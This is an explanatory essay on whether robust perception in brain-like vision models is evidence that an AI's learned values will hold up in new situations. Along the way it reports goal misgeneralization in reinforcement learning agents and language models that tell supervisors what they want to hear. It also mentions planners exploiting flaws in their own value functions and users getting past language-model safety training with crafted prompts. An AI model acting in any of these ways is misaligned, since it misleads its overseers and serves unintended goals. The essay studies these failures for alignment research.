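# Whether robust perception in brain-like models is evidence of robust learned values

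## What robust perception, brain-like models and learned values are

Robust perception is the ability to recognise things correctly when the input is degraded or unfamiliar. A vision network shows it when it still labels a photograph "dog" after someone adds heavy grain. Robust values are values that keep a system acting as its designers intended when circumstances change. An agent that learned to collect a coin in a video game shows them when it still heads for the coin after the designers move it elsewhere in the level. Agents do not always do this. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent that handled the altered levels competently but went to the wrong place.

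Both cases involve a distribution shift, a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it encounters later. Does success in the first case give any reason to expect success in the second? And does it matter if the vision network succeeds because it resembles the brain?

Some researchers hope to make AI safer by copying the brain. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) sorts such proposals by the problem each would address. It places copying the brain's sensory systems under robustness, and working out the brain's loss functions, the quantities that its learning reduces, under specification, which means getting a system to do what its designers intend. The paper favours both projects but treats them as separate.

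### Three kinds of perceptual robustness

The grainy photograph is a case of random corruption. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built the standard test for it, ImageNet-C. They took photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and applied 15 kinds of damage (noise, blur, snow and JPEG compression among them) at five severities each. Their measure is an average:

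$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\left[P_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\right]$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, $x$ an image with correct label $y$, and $c$ a corruption drawn from the set $C$. The expression measures how often the classifier is still right when the image and the corruption are picked at random.

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that someone computes in order to make a particular model go wrong. Mineault and colleagues show a photograph of a chihuahua that a standard network confidently labels "microwave" after a change no person would notice. The measure here is a minimum:

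$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p<b} P\big(f(x+\delta)=y\big)$$

The perturbation $\delta$ can have any size up to the budget $b$, and the classifier's score is its accuracy under the worst such perturbation. The subscript $p$ specifies how to measure size; with $p=\infty$, no pixel value may change by more than $b$. The usual defence is adversarial training, which means training the network on images perturbed in this way.

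Natural distribution shift involves no tampering. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, use the term for test sets of unmodified photographs that someone gathered in a different way, such as ImageNetV2, a repeat of the original ImageNet collection. They also correct for a confusion in older work. Suppose one model falls from 80% accuracy on the standard test to 75% on the new one, and another falls from 90% to 76%. The second is more accurate on the new images and has still lost far more. So they compute effective robustness,

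$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)),$$

where $\mathrm{acc}_1$ and $\mathrm{acc}_2$ are accuracy on the standard and the shifted test, and $\beta$ gives the shifted accuracy one would expect of an ordinary model with that standard accuracy. Hendrycks and Dietterich had met the same problem. ResNet-50, a newer network, made about 77% as many errors on corrupted images as the older AlexNet, averaged over the types of damage, but their measure of the drop from clean to corrupted images suggested that robustness itself had not improved.

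Success at one of these does little to predict success at the others. Taori and colleagues tested 204 models to see whether effective robustness to artificial damage predicted effective robustness on ImageNetV2. Among models with special training or extra data, the correlation was 0.24 for corruptions and −0.05 for adversarial attacks. Among the exceptions, adversarially trained models held up better than expected across neighbouring frames of a video, by 6.7 percentage points on one test set, although ordinary models were still more accurate there.

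Much of the difference between kinds of robustness follows from their definitions. A classifier can have high average accuracy on altered images and still fail when an image is changed in one carefully chosen direction, and a guarantee about tiny changes does not cover a snowstorm, which alters many pixels by a lot. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) explains that better resistance to adversarial perturbations provably improves resistance to random noise. The proof does not extend to most other corruptions, because nobody has a mathematical description of the changes they can produce. In *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019), Laugros, Caplier and Ospici concluded from experiments that the two kinds of robustness in the title are independent, which is a stronger claim than the noise result allows. Resistance to one sort of attack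 also need not carry over to another. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) cites a proof that, on a simple task, robustness to changes that are limited in size at each pixel gives no robustness to rotations.

The strength of the shift and the model's training data also matter, so calling a model robust is incomplete without specifying what it is robust to and what it was trained on. In *CNS-Bench* (2025), a vision transformer beat its rivals when images looked slightly like paintings but fell behind them when the effect was strong. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, note that images scraped from the web already include blur and compression, so a high score on ImageNet-C may reflect familiarity with those distortions. They designed six more unusual distortions, on which the best models matched or beat the best of 19 human observers.

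Robustness also does not guarantee that a model categorizes images as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, generated 1,008 images on which pairs of adversarially trained classifiers gave opposite answers, then asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. Exactly one classifier in each pair could match a given person's choice, so the four classifiers' average agreement with people had to be near 50%. One classifier could still have scored well above the others, but the four scores ranged only from 48.6% to 51.3%. Seventeen other robust models, which were not used to make the images and so were not subject to this constraint, agreed with participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

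### Three senses of "brain-like"

A network can resemble the brain in its wiring, in how it learns, or in what its internal activity looks like.

Brain-likeness is easiest to see in a model's wiring, or architecture. CORnet-S, the network in *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (2019), has few layers, connections that loop back, and parts that its designers assigned to particular areas of the visual cortex. The first stage of VOneNet models copies known properties of V1, the first of those areas.

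The learning rule is the procedure that changes a network's connections. Most artificial networks use backpropagation, which traces an error at the output back through the network and adjusts each connection according to how much it contributed to the error. Leutenegger (2026), in *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution*, lists three reasons to doubt that neurons do this. Backpropagation needs matching connection strengths in both directions, a global error signal, and separate phases for acting and for learning. Some researchers look for neural circuits that could apply the same principle, as in *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits*, where the model learns continuously, without separate phases.

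*Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation* (Song, Millidge and colleagues, 2024) proposes an alternative to backpropagation called prospective configuration. In its example, a bear sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it smells the salmon but, because of an ear injury, hears nothing. Backpropagation weakens the connections behind the failed prediction of sound, and since the prediction of smell shares some of them, the bear's expectation of smelling salmon weakens too. In prospective configuration, the network's activity first settles into the pattern that would have given the right answer, and the connections then change to preserve that pattern, so the bear still expects to smell salmon.

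In the last sense, a model is brain-like if it matches recorded neural activity. Researchers show the same images to an animal and to a model, then try to predict the animal's neural responses from the model's representations, the patterns of internal activity that encode each image. The CORnet-S researchers built a benchmark for this called Brain-Score. It takes the correlation between predicted and actual responses for each recorded neuron, finds the median, and averages such scores with a measure of how well the model predicts behaviour. Researchers can also test whether the model and the brain treat the same pairs of images as similar. This is one way to measure representational alignment, the degree to which two systems judge the same things similar and different.

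A model's match to brain recordings reveals little about whether it is wired like a brain. *System identification of neural systems* (2023) compared markedly different trained architectures with monkey recordings, and the standard deviation of their scores was below 0.03 in every visual area except V1, where the VOneNets scored highest. A high score may not even show that a model closely resembles the brain area it was compared with. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) compared 47 models with brain scans of ten people watching short videos, and for most visual areas several very different models did about as well as the best one. The paper then added a stricter test of whether a model that resembles one brain area also reproduces that area's pattern of similarities to all the other areas. Those patterns barely varied from person to person, but even top-ranked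 models often failed to reproduce them.

Leutenegger held the architecture fixed and varied the learning rule. Accuracy at naming objects ran from 38.8% to 75.0% across four rules, but the trained networks did not differ detectably in their match to LOC, an area that responds to objects. With scans of only three people and low reliability there, a real difference could easily have gone unnoticed. (The result in the paper's title, about V1, did not survive a later check with different analysis choices.)

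Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, call similar behaviour, similar representations and biological plausibility "complementary yet distinct goals". They consider a model brain-like if it differs from a brain no more than one brain differs from another, in both behaviour and internal activity. A model of the visual system could meet that standard for vision without having any preferences between outcomes.

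### Reward, value function, policy and learned value

Reinforcement learning introduces preferences, and a small example can define the terms. A corridor has five squares, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right, with a coin on square 5. An agent starts on one of the other squares and can step left or right.

The reward is the signal that training pushes the agent to increase. Here it is 1 for reaching the coin and 0 for anything else. The value function is the agent's learned estimate of how much reward will follow from a situation. If each step of delay multiplies a future reward by 0.9, the value is 1 on square 4, where the next step reaches the coin, 0.9 on square 3, 0.81 on square 2, and about 0.73 on square 1. The policy is the rule that turns what the agent observes into an action. One such rule is to take the step expected to bring more reward, which in this corridor always means going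 right.

A learned value is whatever the trained agent consistently favours in its choices, whether or not that was the intended aim. It is a tendency to choose, unlike a value function, which is a set of numbers. Training in the corridor doesn't determine which tendency the agent learns. One agent may have tied its numbers to the distance from the coin, and another to the position of the square. With the coin on square 5, both arrive at the same four numbers and behave identically. If the coin is moved to square 1 and both agents start on square 3, the first goes left towards the coin and the second goes right towards square 5.

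A model's goal is underdetermined when the training data fit several goals equally well. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formalizes this idea. Two goals are ambiguous over a set of situations if the same policies are best for both in every situation in the set. The ambiguity is a problem if, in some situation outside the set, every policy that is best for one goal is very bad for the other.

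In larger agents, perception and evaluation can be separate components. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes PlaNet, an agent that plans with three learned models. One infers the current state of the world from observations, another predicts how that state will change, and the third estimates the reward. Vision matters most to the first. Brain-like vision research tries to improve the encoder, the part that turns raw input into a representation. Ngo and colleagues note that if the reward estimate is biased, better predictions can make outcomes worse, because the agent then plans more competently towards the wrong goal.

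### Knowing what people value and being moved by it

A con artist needs to know what the victim hopes for, and an AI model can likewise know human values in detail while its choices serve something else. Ngo and colleagues expect capable models to learn which behaviour their supervisors want and which would displease them. A model could use that knowledge to help, or to tell supervisors what they want to hear, which depends on reading them correctly. Ngo and colleagues cite language models trained on human approval that match their answers to a person's stated views, whether or not those views are true.

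Asking a model what people value therefore tests its knowledge. To test what motivates the model, an experimenter has to make it choose between the human value and something that conflicts with it, such as a higher reward. Human-like representations are primarily a form of knowledge, and they do not determine how a system uses them. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) reports that higher representational alignment does not always bring better performance or more human-like behaviour.

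### When a learned value is robust

A learned value is robust over a range of new situations if the system still chooses actions that serve the intended aim whenever it can.

Goal misgeneralization is competent pursuit of an unintended goal in new situations even though the training reward was correct. The definition in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) requires that the model could have achieved the intended goal in the new setting. This requirement separates wrong goals from lack of ability, so an agent that heads for the moved coin and falls into a pit has a capability problem. The two are often hard to tell apart in practice, as *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) points out, because pursuing the wrong goal in the real world can look like incompetence.

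Much of perceptual robustness is invariance, which means that a response stays the same when an irrelevant property of the input changes. A picture of a dog should be labelled "dog" with or without grain. A robust value, by contrast, often requires a system to change what it does, because serving the same aim in a new situation takes a different action. The corridor agent fails to do this because it always runs right, wherever the coin is.

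Robust perception and robust learned values also differ in how they can be scored. *LAION-C* distorts images without changing their correct labels, so researchers can score answers against the label each photograph had before it was distorted. Taori and colleagues likewise chose natural test sets that people had reviewed for correct labels. People can disagree about labels, as Reznik's participants did, but researchers can remove ambiguous pictures by hand, as Li and colleagues did, and still have a test.

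A new situation that calls for a value judgement has no clean original to compare it with. The designers may never have considered it, so there may be no intention to refer to, and the people it affects may disagree. Appealing to the brain does not settle which judgement is right. Mineault and colleagues observe that humans wage war and favour their own groups, and that using one admirable person as a template raises its own philosophical problems. They recommend copying selected properties, such as robust perception and the capacity for cooperation, but choosing them already requires a judgement about which properties are good. The coin game avoids these problems because its designers wrote down the aim before they moved the coin. Outside such games, an experimenter has to fix the intended aim in advance or accept that some cases have no agreed score.

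## The argument from robust vision to robust values

Suppose a vision model that resembles the brain sees well in bad conditions. Four premises lead from there to a conclusion about values:

1. Brain-like systems see robustly.
2. Their likeness to the brain causes that robustness.
3. Brain-like systems learn values with the same machinery they use to learn to see.
4. Whatever protects their perception also prevents the failures that befall learned values.

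If all four are true, the values of a brain-like system should hold up in new situations too.

The first two premises have had wide support, at least for adversarial attacks. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* (Guo et al., 2022) describes a "general belief" that artificial systems will resist such attacks if they copy the neural representations behind primate vision. The paper's experiment casts doubt on this belief, because neurons in monkeys' visual systems proved about as easy to mislead as adversarially trained networks. However, *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)* (Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog, 2022) questions the paper's interpretation of the result.

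The second premise matters because a brain-like model could be robust for some unrelated reason. If its first layer blurred images and the blur alone removed the noise, any network with blurred input would be equally robust. Blur has no obvious counterpart in the learning of goals, so the model's robust vision would not be evidence of robust values.

"The same machinery" in the third premise could mean the same wiring, the same learning rule or the same representations. A system might share only one of these between seeing and valuing. PlaNet, for instance, uses separate models for seeing and valuing.

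Even if a model uses all the same machinery for seeing and valuing, the fourth premise can fail. The two agents in the corridor could have had identical networks and perfect vision and still learned different goals, so better vision would not have prevented the mistake.

### The argument from a uniform cortex

The most direct version of the argument comes from a LessWrong thread about Guo's paper, with the same title as the paper. LessWrong is an online forum that hosts AI safety discussions. One commenter asked whether the result implied that value alignment, or getting an AI to hold the intended values, is "actually kinda easy". Someone asked for more detail, and the reasoning was as follows.

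- Neurons in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system, are about as vulnerable to adversarial images as the artificial neurons of an adversarially trained network.
- The human cortex has more or less the same structure everywhere, whether an area deals with vision, movement, language or abstract planning.
- A person's concept of "good" should therefore be about as robust as the same person's concept of "dog".
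- Machines already match monkeys on visual concepts, and people are much like monkeys, so a machine could develop a concept of "good" at least as robust as a person's.

The argument uses the uniform structure of the cortex as its third premise. This gives weaker support than it seems to, because areas with the same structure can still learn from very different material. People rarely dispute whether an animal is a dog, and a child sees many clear examples of dogs. Examples of "good" are more varied and more disputed, so the same learning process might produce a less reliable concept of good.

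It is also unclear what "about as robust" would mean for a concept like "good". Tests on images limit how much an image can be changed, but there is no agreed way to measure the distance between two moral situations. Changing even one small detail, such as whether a patient consented to an operation, can reverse the correct moral judgment.

The conclusion is also only comparative, so a machine's concept of "good" could be as robust as a person's while both are fragile. Guo's finding leaves that possibility open, because it shows that monkey and machine neurons are comparably robust and that researchers can mislead both.

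The commenter saw this problem and reversed the argument in the same comment. If researchers can alter a picture of a dog until a monkey's neurons respond as they would to a pressure gauge, a powerful optimiser might do the same to whatever in a human brain detects virtue. The commenter concluded that "robust value alignment is so hard, it doesn't even work on humans". Someone replied in agreement and added that working out what people value would not be enough to make an AI safe. That is a separate objection, since a machine could have a flawless concept of "good" and not act on it.

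### Analogies with ordinary machine learning

Other writers compare values with perception without relying on the brain. Katja Grace (2019), in *But exactly how complex and fragile?*, responds to the worry that human values are too complicated to write down without leaving out something vital, as when a designer forgets to specify that consciousness is good. Grace likens this to describing a face and forgetting to mention nostrils. A modern machine-learning system instead learns what faces look like from examples, and its imperfect impression of a face would usually still be very face-like. By analogy, a system that learned values the same way might get them nearly right.

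Joe Carlsmith (2025) makes a more cautious comparison in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* Carlsmith asks whether an AI that is not merely pretending to share its trainers' aims will still have safe motivations when it meets new kinds of input. Carlsmith thinks less human-like motivations make this harder, because people would struggle to predict how they apply in a given case. But he takes some comfort from how often machine learning in general copes with inputs unlike its training data, and from how well existing methods have aligned current systems.

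Both comparisons draw on how learning systems usually behave, whereas Stanislav Fort's *Solving adversarial attacks in computer vision as a baby version of general AI alignment* (2024) draws a warning from the exceptions. The paper argues that computer vision and alignment both require people to convey to a machine a function that they know but cannot write down. In vision, they do this with labelled photographs, and the trained machine agrees with people about most new images, even under heavy random noise. Yet a small, carefully chosen change can turn an image that a network rates 80% likely to be a tortoise into one that it rates 99.999% likely to be a tank.

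Fort explains how such failures can be both extremely rare and very numerous. A greyscale image of 1,000 pixels, each with 256 shades, has about $10^{2408}$ possible versions. If only one version in $10^{20}$ fooled a network, a test on a million random versions would almost certainly find no failures, yet about $10^{2388}$ would exist, and a deliberate search could find some of them. Similarly, a system that has learned human values from examples could agree with people in every case they think to check and still have many failures that a deliberate search could find.

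Fort regards adversarial training as patching holes one at a time, and compares it with safety training for language models, which users repeatedly get around with specially designed prompts. Vision is the easier problem because it has clear benchmarks and a narrower aim, so he recommends solving it first and reusing the ideas. His defence for vision networks borrows from biology, but he does not claim that robust vision would give a network robust values. A solution in vision would help alignment researchers only if it worked for a reason that also applied to values.

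It is uncertain whether robust perception is evidence of robust values. A network should respond to an adversarially perturbed image as it did to the original, but an agent meant to collect a coin should act differently when the coin has moved. The agent would not learn which way to run from a defence that makes a network ignore tiny changes.

### What the NeuroAI roadmap claims

Mineault and colleagues come closer to the full argument in their roadmap. They say that AI systems "need robust sensory systems to be safe". To find out how brains achieve this robustness, they propose building sensory digital twins, networks trained to predict how an animal's neurons respond to any sight or sound. Researchers could then analyze a twin to learn how it forms robust representations, and build the same method into AI.

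This plan assumes that robustness can pass from a brain to a model. Mineault and colleagues tested that assumption in a simulation, using an adversarially trained network as a stand-in for the brain and training student networks to imitate it on a simple digit-recognition task. Students that copied the teacher's internal activity as well as its answers resisted attacks better. With the least training data, accuracy under attack rose from 45% to 62%. Ordinary adversarial training reached 68%, and adding activity-copying to it gained at most about one percentage point. In a harder image task, the benefit shrank and then vanished as the researchers added noise to the teacher's activity, which recordings from a real brain would also contain. They conclude that the direct route from neural data to robust networks looks rather narrow, though they still hope that the brain will inspire new methods.

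The chapter on sensory systems makes only a modest claim about anything resembling values, and that claim concerns how well an AI understands people. It warns that an AI without a human grasp of causality, context or social norms may misinterpret human instructions in unfamiliar situations. A good model of the human senses could also help an AI predict how a person would react to a scene.

To address values themselves, Mineault and colleagues turn to the brain's loss and reward functions. They hope that identifying these functions would let researchers give AI human-aligned goals and also obtain representations that generalise well. On that account, the right objective produces robust perception, but we can't necessarily infer a system's objective from how robustly it perceives. For example, one study reviewed in their roadmap compared a language model trained to predict the next word with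 one trained to translate German into English. Their representations were equally good at predicting the brain activity of people who spoke only English and were listening to podcasts. If models trained on such different objectives match the brain equally well, a match to the brain is poor evidence about what a system's training encouraged it to do.

The roadmap also reports that researchers fine-tuned language models on brain scans of people making moral decisions and found no effect. Mineault and colleagues note that there may have been too little data, so the result counts only slightly against the approach.

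A chapter by the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, one of the roadmap's contributors, goes further than the rest by proposing to train AI in stages that follow animal evolution, from movement and basic sensing to cooperation, tool use and language. Systems trained this way should make fewer "alien errors", such as calling a cow a camel because it is standing on sand. They should also share basic behaviours and value structures with people, which would make them easier to align, much as dogs were easier to domesticate because they shared social instincts with humans. A shared developmental history would then produce both better perception and better values.

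Even if Zador is right, a brain-like vision model's robustness would not be a sign of good values. The chapter describes the social stages of training as particularly important for safety, and a network that learns only to label photographs never goes through them. The proposal also comes without results, so the idea that the two benefits occur together is still a hypothesis to test.

### Three strengths of inference

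These arguments differ in how closely they connect values to vision. Grace, Carlsmith and Fort reason by analogy, while Zador and the forum commenter suggest a common cause. The connection would be closer still if robust perception were a necessary part of robust values.

An analogy needs evidence that the two problems are alike in the ways that matter. It would help to have a track record of techniques that first made vision networks robust and later, with little modification, made agents pursue the intended goal in new situations. Without such a track record, the analogy may suggest which experiments to run, as Fort intends, but it gives little basis for predicting their results.

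The common-cause argument makes a sharper prediction. Let $R$ mean that a system sees robustly, $V$ that its learned values are robust, and $C$ that it has the brain-like property supposed to produce both. If robust vision is informative about values only through $C$, then

$$P(V\mid R)=P(V\mid C)\,P(C\mid R)+P(V\mid \neg C)\,P(\neg C\mid R).$$

Suppose robust vision raises the probability that the system has the property from 30% to 90%. If values are robust in 50% of systems with the property and 20% of those without it, the probability of robust values rises from 29% to 47%. If values are robust in 20% of both groups, the probability stays at 20%, however strong the link between the property and robust vision.

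Vision experiments can show how well robust vision indicates the brain-like property, but not whether that property improves values. To test that, researchers would have to train otherwise identical agents with and without the property and compare which goals they pursue when circumstances change. They would also need a comparison group whose vision was equally robust for another reason, such as adversarial training. If that group's values were just as robust, the benefit would come from robust vision itself or something else the groups shared, and the brain-like property would not be needed.

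The claim that robust values require robust perception needs a more careful account of what counts as a value. An agent that mistakes a coin for a wall has a capability problem, but it may still prefer coins. Perception becomes part of the value when the agent's learned value function evaluates situations using the same representations, because perceptual errors then make its evaluations wrong too.

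The discussion *Do the safety properties of powerful AI systems need to be adversarially robust?* (2023) gives a reason to worry about such errors. It questions where an adversary would come from if nobody was attacking the system. One reply pointed to the agent's own planner, which looks for actions that the value function rates highly. If the value function overrates some outcome, the planner will tend to find it, so the value function has to withstand a search for its mistakes. A vision network that resists changes of a few shades per pixel has passed a different and probably much easier test, since a planner can look for outcomes that differ from the training data in any way.

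Evidence for necessity would come from damaging an agent's perception while leaving the rest alone, and checking whether its choices then stop serving the intended aim even where it could still have achieved it. But even if the connection held, good perception would not be enough. When $V$ cannot occur without $R$, the probability rule is simple:

$$P(V\mid R)=\frac{P(V)}{P(R)}.$$

If the prior probability is 20% for robust values and 80% for robust perception, finding that a system has robust perception can raise the probability that it has robust values only to 25%. The more common robust perception is, the weaker the evidence it provides for robust values.

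### The case for pessimism

Anyone who treats robust vision as good news about values must treat fragile vision as bad news. This follows from the fact that the overall probability of robust values is an average over the two cases:

$$P(V)=P(V\mid R)\,P(R)+P(V\mid \neg R)\,P(\neg R).$$

If robust vision raises the probability of robust values above the average, fragile vision has to lower it. The two effects can differ greatly in size. In the example where robust perception is necessary for robust values, robust vision raises the probability from 20% to 25%, and fragile vision lowers it to zero.

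Fort concludes that if researchers cannot remove adversarial failures from image classifiers, where the task is narrow and the right answers are known, they should not expect it to be easier with general AI systems. He cites Nicholas Carlini, a leading researcher on adversarial attacks, who told AI safety researchers at a 2024 workshop that his field had written over 9,000 papers in ten years and got nowhere. Carlini added that the safety researchers had a harder problem and less time to solve it.

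The same networks can therefore support Carlsmith's reassuring conclusion if robust vision means accuracy on unfamiliar but ordinary photographs, or Fort's warning if it means resisting adversarial attacks, which still cause them to make errors. Brain-like models would justify more optimism only if they were robust in the way that learned values will need to be, and only if their likeness to the brain made them so.

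## How robust brain-like vision models are, and why

In *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020) measured how well each of 30 networks predicted the responses of 102 neurons in monkey V1, the first area of the visual cortex, and how often each network was still right under a weak adversarial attack. Networks that matched V1 better were more robust, with a correlation of 0.85, or 0.73 without the three adversarially trained networks. To test whether the likeness to the brain causes the robustness, they then built a simulated V1 into a network and measured the effect.

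### A simulated visual cortex

VOneNet replaces the first block of an ordinary network with a fixed model of V1. An image first passes through a bank of filters, each responding to stripes of a particular width and orientation. Half the units act like V1's simple cells, whose response depends on exactly where a stripe falls, and half like its complex cells, which tolerate small shifts. Finally, the model adds random noise to each unit, with variance equal to the unit's activity, because a real neuron's response to the same image varies in roughly that way. The rest of the network learns from ImageNet as usual.

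The table shows the percentage of images that each of three versions of ResNet-50 labelled correctly. The attacks were weak. The strongest attack with a per-pixel limit could change each pixel by at most 1/255 of the brightness range.

| Version of ResNet-50 | Clean images | Corrupted images (ImageNet-C) | Adversarial attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.6 | 38.8 | 16.4 |
| Adversarially trained | 62.4 | 32.3 | 52.3 |
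| With simulated V1 | 71.7 | 40.0 | 51.1 |

The simulated V1 protected against attacks about as well as adversarial training did, and it reduced accuracy on clean images less. It barely helped with corrupted images.

Dapello and colleagues then removed or altered parts of the front end to see which mattered. Removing the noise lowered accuracy under attack by 30.6 percentage points, leaving the network only about four points above the ordinary one. The filters contributed too, since the same noise in an ordinary ResNet-50 gave less than half the total improvement. But the filters did not have to match the monkey's closely. Drawing their properties evenly from the biological range, instead of in V1's proportions, made no measurable difference to accuracy under attack.

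The noise result also weakens the correlation that prompted the project. The front end predicted V1 responses about equally well with and without noise, but the two versions differed greatly in robustness. A good match to V1 is therefore not enough to make a network robust.

Some of the gain may not be real, because noise can hide the gradient that most attacks follow. The gradient indicates how the network's error would change if each pixel changed slightly. When it is hidden, an attack can fail even though images that would fool the network exist. Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, had to drop all seven VOneNets from a larger comparison because AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, did not run properly on them. They suspect that earlier studies overestimated these networks' robustness.

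However, a test that would not run does not show that a network is fragile. As precautions, Dapello and colleagues averaged ten estimates of the gradient at every step of an attack and confirmed that stronger attacks eventually pushed accuracy to zero. When they switched the noise off during the attack so that it could not obscure the gradient, the network kept more than half of its gain. Training with noise had evidently changed what the later layers learned. The 51.1% figure may be too high, but the improvement is probably at least partly real.

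### Copying a later stage of vision

Two years later the same laboratory tried to copy the inferior temporal (IT) cortex, where neurons respond to whole objects. *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations* (2022) used recordings from six monkeys. The researchers trained networks to recognise objects while making a late layer's activity more like the recorded activity. They then tested the similarity on recordings from monkeys not used in training. Networks that became more IT-like made errors more like people's and resisted attacks better.

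These gains carried over to pictures in a different style, but not to object categories missing from the recordings. A general method of seeing robustly should have helped with new categories too, so the networks seem to have learned something narrower about the objects the monkeys had looked at. That is a poor sign for the argument about values, which depends on the benefits of brain-likeness extending much further than from one set of objects to another.

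It is also unclear what makes such networks more robust. One possible explanation is a bias toward coarse patterns over fine detail, since adversarial perturbations could lie in the fine detail. *Low Spatial Frequency and the Human Channel Biases Emerge in Neurally Aligned Models* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports that networks trained to resemble neural activity do develop this bias, but that it does not explain their robustness.

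### Brain-likeness across 144 models

If being brain-like generally makes vision models more robust, then more brain-like models should tend to be more robust even when nobody designed them to test the idea. Hoak and colleagues scored 144 existing vision models on 105 benchmarks from Brain-Score. Some benchmarks measure how closely a model matches neural recordings, some how closely it matches human behaviour, and others how well it performs tasks such as recognising corrupted images. The researchers also ran AutoAttack on every model, with pixel changes of up to 0.25/255, 0.5/255 and 1/255.

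Average scores predicted little about accuracy under attack. The match to neural recordings accounted for 9.4% of the variation in accuracy under the weakest attack and 2.9% under the strongest, where the relationship was no longer statistically significant. The match to human behaviour accounted for 5.7% and almost none, respectively. Plain task performance was a better predictor than either under the weakest attack, accounting for 19.4% of the variation.

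Some individual benchmarks predicted robustness better than the averages did. Under the strongest attack, the best neural predictor was how closely a model matched texture responses in V2, the area after V1, and models that judged objects by shape instead of texture also tended to be more robust. But 105 benchmarks and three attack strengths make 315 correlations, and some of those would look strong by chance.

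It is also unclear whether being brain-like makes a model robust. Some of the 144 models had undergone adversarial training, and in the 2020 comparison the adversarially trained networks matched V1 better than any other trained network. Adversarial training can apparently make a network both more robust and more brain-like, and the two would then be correlated even if brain-likeness contributed nothing to robustness.

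The weak averages do not rule out a real effect, because brain-alignment scores may not distinguish models well. Höfling and colleagues cite earlier studies in which very different models received similar scores, and a measure that cannot tell models apart would not predict their robustness.

### How robust brains are

All of this assumes that the primate brain is robust enough to be worth copying. Guo and colleagues tested this assumption by attacking a monkey's neurons with altered images. An attack on an artificial network uses complete knowledge of its connections. Nobody has that knowledge for a monkey, so they recorded from electrodes in the monkey's IT cortex while it viewed images, and fitted a network to predict the responses at 21 recording sites. They used this network to compute the perturbations that should shift each site's response the most, showed the altered images to the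 monkey in the next session, and refitted the network to the new responses. The attacks became steadily more effective over six days.

Their measure of a site's sensitivity is

$$\tilde{s}_i(\epsilon)=\frac{1}{\sigma_i}\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_2<\epsilon}\left|r_i(x)-r_i(x+\delta)\right|\right].$$

Here $r_i(x)$ is the response of site $i$ to image $x$, and $\sigma_i$ is how much that response normally varies across unaltered images. The size of a perturbation $\delta$ is the square root of the sum of its squared changes to the pixel values, so turning one pixel from black to white is a perturbation of size 1.73. Dividing by $\sigma_i$ lets us compare neurons with artificial units.

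Units in an ordinary ResNet-50 were about ten times as sensitive as the monkey's sites. Units in two adversarially trained networks were slightly less sensitive than the sites. The estimate for the monkey is a lower bound, because the attacks relied on an imperfect model of the sites. When a picture came from a category that a site normally responded to weakly, attacks of size 10 could raise the response to an average of 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for the site's preferred category. Even perturbations of size 1 changed the responses, although people who tried to spot them were right 51% of the time, which is about chance.

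An animal's perception may be robust even if its individual neurons are not. Lonnqvist and colleagues assume that the monkey was not fooled, which the experiment did not test. If so, they argue, the brain must spread an object's identity over many neurons, so that an error in one of them does little harm. They add that artificial networks can be robust without having robust units, and can have robust units without being robust. Guo and colleagues had left open whether primate recognition is less robust than it seems or the brain corrects the errors at a later stage.

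The monkey also had very little time. Each image appeared for 100 milliseconds, and the researchers counted only the spikes from 70 to 170 milliseconds after it appeared. A commenter in the LessWrong thread about the paper was willing to bet that a monkey with longer to look would get the answer right. Another suggested that neural networks resemble a person's split-second judgement more than a considered one.

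The best evidence on both points comes from experiments with people. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, 2023) used networks to compute perturbations of photographs and asked people to sort the results into nine categories, such as dog, bird and crab. Perturbations from an ordinary network hardly affected anyone. Perturbations of size 30 from an adversarially trained network made people abandon the original category about 90% of the time. When the researchers aimed for a particular wrong category, people chose it 60% of the time, against about 11% by chance. The disruption was much the same whether people saw the image for 100 or 800 milliseconds.

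This does not fully answer the objection about viewing time, because these perturbations were much larger than the ones the monkey saw. A change of size 30, spread evenly over the 150,528 pixel values in each image, would shift every value by about 8% of its range. Guo and colleagues note that above size 20, people are easily fooled by simply pasting in another object. The attacks were still far more efficient than a crude edit, since blending in a photograph from the target category had no effect within the same limit. But if a perturbation puts a recognisable crab over a dog, a person who answers "crab" has not clearly made a mistake.

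In a small study for *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) showed people attacked images that had fooled their best network. The images came from CIFAR-10, a collection of very small images. They estimate that people would get only about 90% right on the full attacked test set, because the attack had changed roughly one image in ten so much that the original label no longer fitted.

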